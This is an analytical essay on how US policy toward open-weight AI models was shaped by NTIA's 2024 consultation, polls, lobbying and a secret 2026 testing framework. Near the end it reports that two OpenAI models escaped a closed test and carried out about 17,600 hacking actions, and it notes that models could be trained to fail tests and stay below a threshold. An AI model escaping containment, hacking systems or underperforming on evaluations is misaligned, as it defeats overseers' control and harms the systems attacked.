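The initiative promotes open source and chose comments it found "compelling", so its list cannot show how opinion was divided. The list still includes some caution. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted the government to define "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk" models and set thresholds for them, but also feared that strict rules would concentrate the market.

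In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who later helped AIPI with its California poll, tried to count the comments on each side. He gave all 332 comments, more than half a million words, to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyse. He gave them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in batches, because it could hold only about 150,000 words at a time. Both models estimated that roughly 80 per cent of the comments were broadly in favour of open-source AI. Ball did not check the estimates by hand, but his impression was that the split was nearer 70 to 30.

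Support for open models came from well beyond the technology industry. The National Association of Manufacturers, the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress all wrote in favour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions. Almost all the organisations that wanted a ban or severe limits were nonprofits concerned with AI safety.

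Ball was not neutral about the comments he counted. He had submitted one himself, and he concluded from the result that openness should be the default and that its opponents should bear the burden of proof. He has since voiced doubts about openness, in his "dystopian hellscape" remark of July 2026. The finding that most comments were favourable is still probably right, because two AI models and a human reader agreed on it and the named organisations fit the pattern. The exact percentage is much less certain.

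The count also depends on a broad definition of support. Many of the commenters Ball counted as supportive thought developers should release the most advanced models, or similar ones, only after a delay. Others wanted "appropriate safeguards", which Ball criticised as a way of avoiding the choice, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can alter. The count therefore does not show that 80 per cent of commenters wanted unrestricted release.

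### What NTIA recommended, and what remains of it

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, about four months after comments closed. It chose to monitor the risks and prepare to act, rather than restrict the weights or accept and promote openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict the weights of these models "at this time", but to keep the option of restricting some of them later.

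The full report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government repeatedly gather evidence, compare it with agreed indicators of danger, and restrict access or reduce the risk in some other way if the indicators warrant it. It suggested tracking, among other things, how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. The report acknowledges that, under this plan, evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released models capable of causing it.

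NTIA's press release was more favorable to open models than its report. In the release, NTIA (2024) announced recommendations "embracing openness" under the headline that it "supports open models", while the report's central finding was that nobody yet knew enough to make a permanent decision. The headline didn't mention that restriction was still possible.

NTIA's consultation does well on the four tests for developers' consultations but fails one, because the people who replied were not a cross-section of the public. NTIA asked about release itself before making its recommendation, and one of its three options was to restrict release. It says its findings rest "in large part" on the comments and on further outreach, including two public events with policy and technology experts. It is harder to tell whether the comments changed anyone's mind, since the agency might have reached the same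 cautious conclusion without them.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the policy of not restricting open weights has lasted. Earlier that month, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule limiting where companies could send the weights of the most capable closed models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and its plans since then have encouraged open models.

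NTIA's other recommendation, to gather and evaluate evidence, is in a weaker position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the government. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre may still be gathering evidence, but people outside the government have less of it to evaluate.

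### Why the comments and the 2023 poll disagree

Six months before the consultation, 47 per cent of American voters opposed open sourcing powerful models and 23 per cent supported it. Among NTIA's commenters, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Both results can be accurate because different people were answering different questions.

Self-selection could account for the whole reversal. The poll had 23 supporters for every 47 opponents, while Ball estimated that the comments had 70 for every 30. If voters were divided as the poll suggests, supporters would only need to be about 4.8 times as likely as opponents to write in, since (70/30) ÷ (23/47) is 4.8. On the AI models' estimate of 80 per cent support, they would need to be 8.2 times as likely. Differences that large are plausible when only 332 comments arrive from a country of about 260 million adults.

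Organised interests make such a gap likely. A start-up that builds on downloaded models could lose its product if the government restricted them, while hardly anyone expects to be a victim of a cyberattack that an open model made possible. Safety nonprofits wrote on behalf of people worried about such attacks, but there are fewer safety nonprofits than technology companies.

Commenters also knew much more about the subject. They could tell weights from source code, and many had used both open and closed models. People may come to support openness as they learn about it, but the comments can't show this, because most people who understood weights in early 2024 had learned about them by working with AI, which also gave them a personal stake in the outcome.

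Finally, voters and commenters answered different questions. AIPI asked whether "we should open source powerful AI models". NTIA asked what policy the government should adopt, and Ball then sorted the replies by whether they were broadly favourable. Someone who wanted leading models kept closed for a year and then published could have answered no to AIPI and still been counted as a supporter by Ball. Nobody put the same question to both groups, so it is unknown how much of the reversal is due to this difference.

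The table below shows which claims each source can support.

| Claim | NTIA's comments | The 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Most people and groups that replied to the government opposed restrictions | Good evidence | No evidence |
| More American voters opposed than supported open sourcing powerful models | No evidence | Good evidence for 2023 |
| A proposed rule would be hard to enforce, or would harm research | Useful arguments, which readers can check | No evidence |
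| The public would favour openness if it understood the issue | Weak evidence | No evidence |

The comments are more useful than the poll to an official drafting a rule, because a commenter can explain, for instance, that a threshold based on computing power will soon be out of date.

### Consultations since 2024

Later government consultations drew many more replies but asked much less about weights.

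| Consultation | Replies | Place of openness | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission on a code of practice for general-purpose models, 2024 | Almost 430 | Not one of the main topics | The replies informed the drafting of the code |
| White House on its AI Action Plan, early 2025 | Over 10,000 | One of about 20 suggested topics | A plan that encourages open models |
| Canadian government on its AI strategy, October 2025 | Over 11,300 | Not one of the eight themes | A published summary, prepared with the help of AI |

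In its request for input, the American government listed "open source development" among many topics, including chips, energy and education, but did not ask whether it should restrict weights. The resulting AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, and leaves each decision on release to the developer. Just Security reports that supporters of open source were pleased with the plan, and adds that the executive branch has limited resources and influence in this area. The plan does not include how many of the 10,000 comments discussed open models or which side they took, so it isn't evidence that the public wanted this policy.

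In Europe, the main decision came before the consultations. The AI Act already gave certain open models lighter duties, and the Commission was asking how to apply the law. In spring 2025 it consulted again, on guidelines to the Act that now explain when a model counts as open enough to qualify. For example, the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The exemption does not cover the duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". These details matter a great deal to developers, but the consultation came too late for anyone who thinks powerful models should not be published at all.

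In early 2026 the Commission also invited views on how to strengthen Europe's open-source sector and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. A question like that attracts people who already value open source, so the responses would be a poor measure of opposition to publishing weights. Altman's poll on X had a similar limitation because it asked which model OpenAI should open.

Canada's consultation, which lasted 30 days like NTIA's, received the most replies. Its themes included research, investment, infrastructure and public trust. Respondents could mention open models under several of these, but the government did not ask them to choose between releasing and restricting weights. Because the consultation was broad, its replies are less informative about open weights than the 332 that NTIA received.

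### The testing framework of August 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they were to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

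The order does not mention open weights. It directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and includes no period for public comment. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, which protects both open and closed developers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent in edits in late July, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, which cites Politico. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports instead that these firms and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the main meeting. Both accounts could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

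That meeting took place at the White House on 4 August. Microsoft attended along with the three laboratories, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open-weight models, also took part, and the participants discussed open models, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

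The framework's contents are known only through people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people gave Politico the same account of the exemption. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as applying to open models made by American companies.

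Chinese open models fall outside Trump's AI framework because it depends on developers cooperating with the US government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The exemption is odd because the government would ask to test a closed American model but not an equally capable open one, even though only the closed one can be withdrawn after release. A reasonable defence is that open models have usually trailed closed ones by some months, so officials can learn what open models will soon be able to do by testing the leading closed ones. This defence fails if an American developer releases an open model that leads the field, or one that is unusually good at something the closed models were not tested for.

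Officials themselves seem to have had doubts about exempting open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that they told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding these models to the framework. By 13 August the White House was preparing to do so, according to PYMNTS. A month later it had still not published the framework, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Without the text, the public cannot tell whether the exemption still exists.

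### Who lobbied

The open letter in favour of open weights is dated 24 July 2026, eleven days before the meeting. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) identifies Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders. The first version had 25 signatories, and a later one published by Microsoft has about 270. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed only the later version, and Anthropic signed neither.

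Besides opposing restrictions, the letter calls for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. It also asks policymakers not to treat distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft in itself. That request is more about competition between companies than about whether the public may download a model.

Almost all the signatories are technology companies, their investors or technical foundations. Some mainly use AI rather than develop it. Gioino reports that DoorDash, a delivery company that signed the letter, plans to move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are far cheaper. Stack Overflow also signed, which is relevant to interpreting its survey of developers. The list contains no trade union, patients' group or consumer association. The later version still represents much the same part of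 society as the first, though it may have ten times as many names.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also saw the president, the commerce secretary and the treasury secretary in the week before the meeting, according to Mitchell. The Treasury was one of the three departments responsible for producing the framework. The timing makes it plausible that lobbying helped to secure the exemption, but does not prove it. Officials had other reasons to exempt open models, including the models' lower abilities and the administration's existing support for them.

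The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, has made similar requests for almost three years. In 2024 it asked NTIA not to restrict open models. BSA's *US* (2026) summarises its July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, which asked for "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that threaten national security and for a single national standard to replace state laws. According to Dille, its December appeal to lawmakers stressed that open-weight models lower the cost of AI for businesses in many sectors. A trade association can keep up this effort under different administrations, and is much more likely to have followed the issue since 2024 than someone who sent NTIA a single comment that year.

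Pressure from elected politicians was mostly about China. In July, Senator Cotton's office published a letter to the commerce secretary warning that Chinese open-weight models might contain hidden backdoors and that checking them gives only limited assurance. It cited an estimate that almost 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that the administration's unpredictable treatment of American closed models was driving customers to Chinese ones. They asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could challenge a decision. Senators answer to voters, so these letters were a form of democratic pressure, but neither is evidence of what voters think about publishing weights.

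### The public's part, and the case for secrecy

The public had no formal part in the framework. Nobody outside the process could comment on a draft, and only selected companies can see the final text. Polls in 2026 found large majorities for testing the most powerful systems before release, but none included a question about exempting open-weight models, so neither the White House nor its critics can claim public support for their position on the exemption.

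People who disagree about much else objected to the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind the results. The centre-left Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories worried that a private rulebook may give a head start to the companies that have read it.

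Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and note that the document is still changing. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that even where material was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. A developer that knew the exact test tasks could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Attackers might use test results to find software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Companies are handing over unreleased models voluntarily, and might stop if their trade secrets became public. The danger is real. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to an analysis by Hugging Face that Mitchell cites.

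But these reasons apply to the tests and their results more than to the rules. Publishing the fact that open models are exempt, or the name of the official who decides which models are covered, would not help anyone cheat. The order itself classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it names that official, the director of the National Security Agency. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

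The argument that the framework is still changing is a better reason to hold back a final version than to avoid asking for comments. Governments usually consult on drafts because they expect to change them. A 30-day comment period would have used half of the 60 days the order allowed, but the White House could have met its deadline with a provisional text and invited comments afterwards, particularly on the exemption, which officials were already reconsidering.

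NTIA's consultation shows that much of this discussion can take place in public. The agency asked commenters to leave out confidential information and still received detailed advice on security, testing and enforcement. A similar consultation on the framework could cover whether a developer should submit an open-weight model for testing before publishing it, and what should happen if the model fails.
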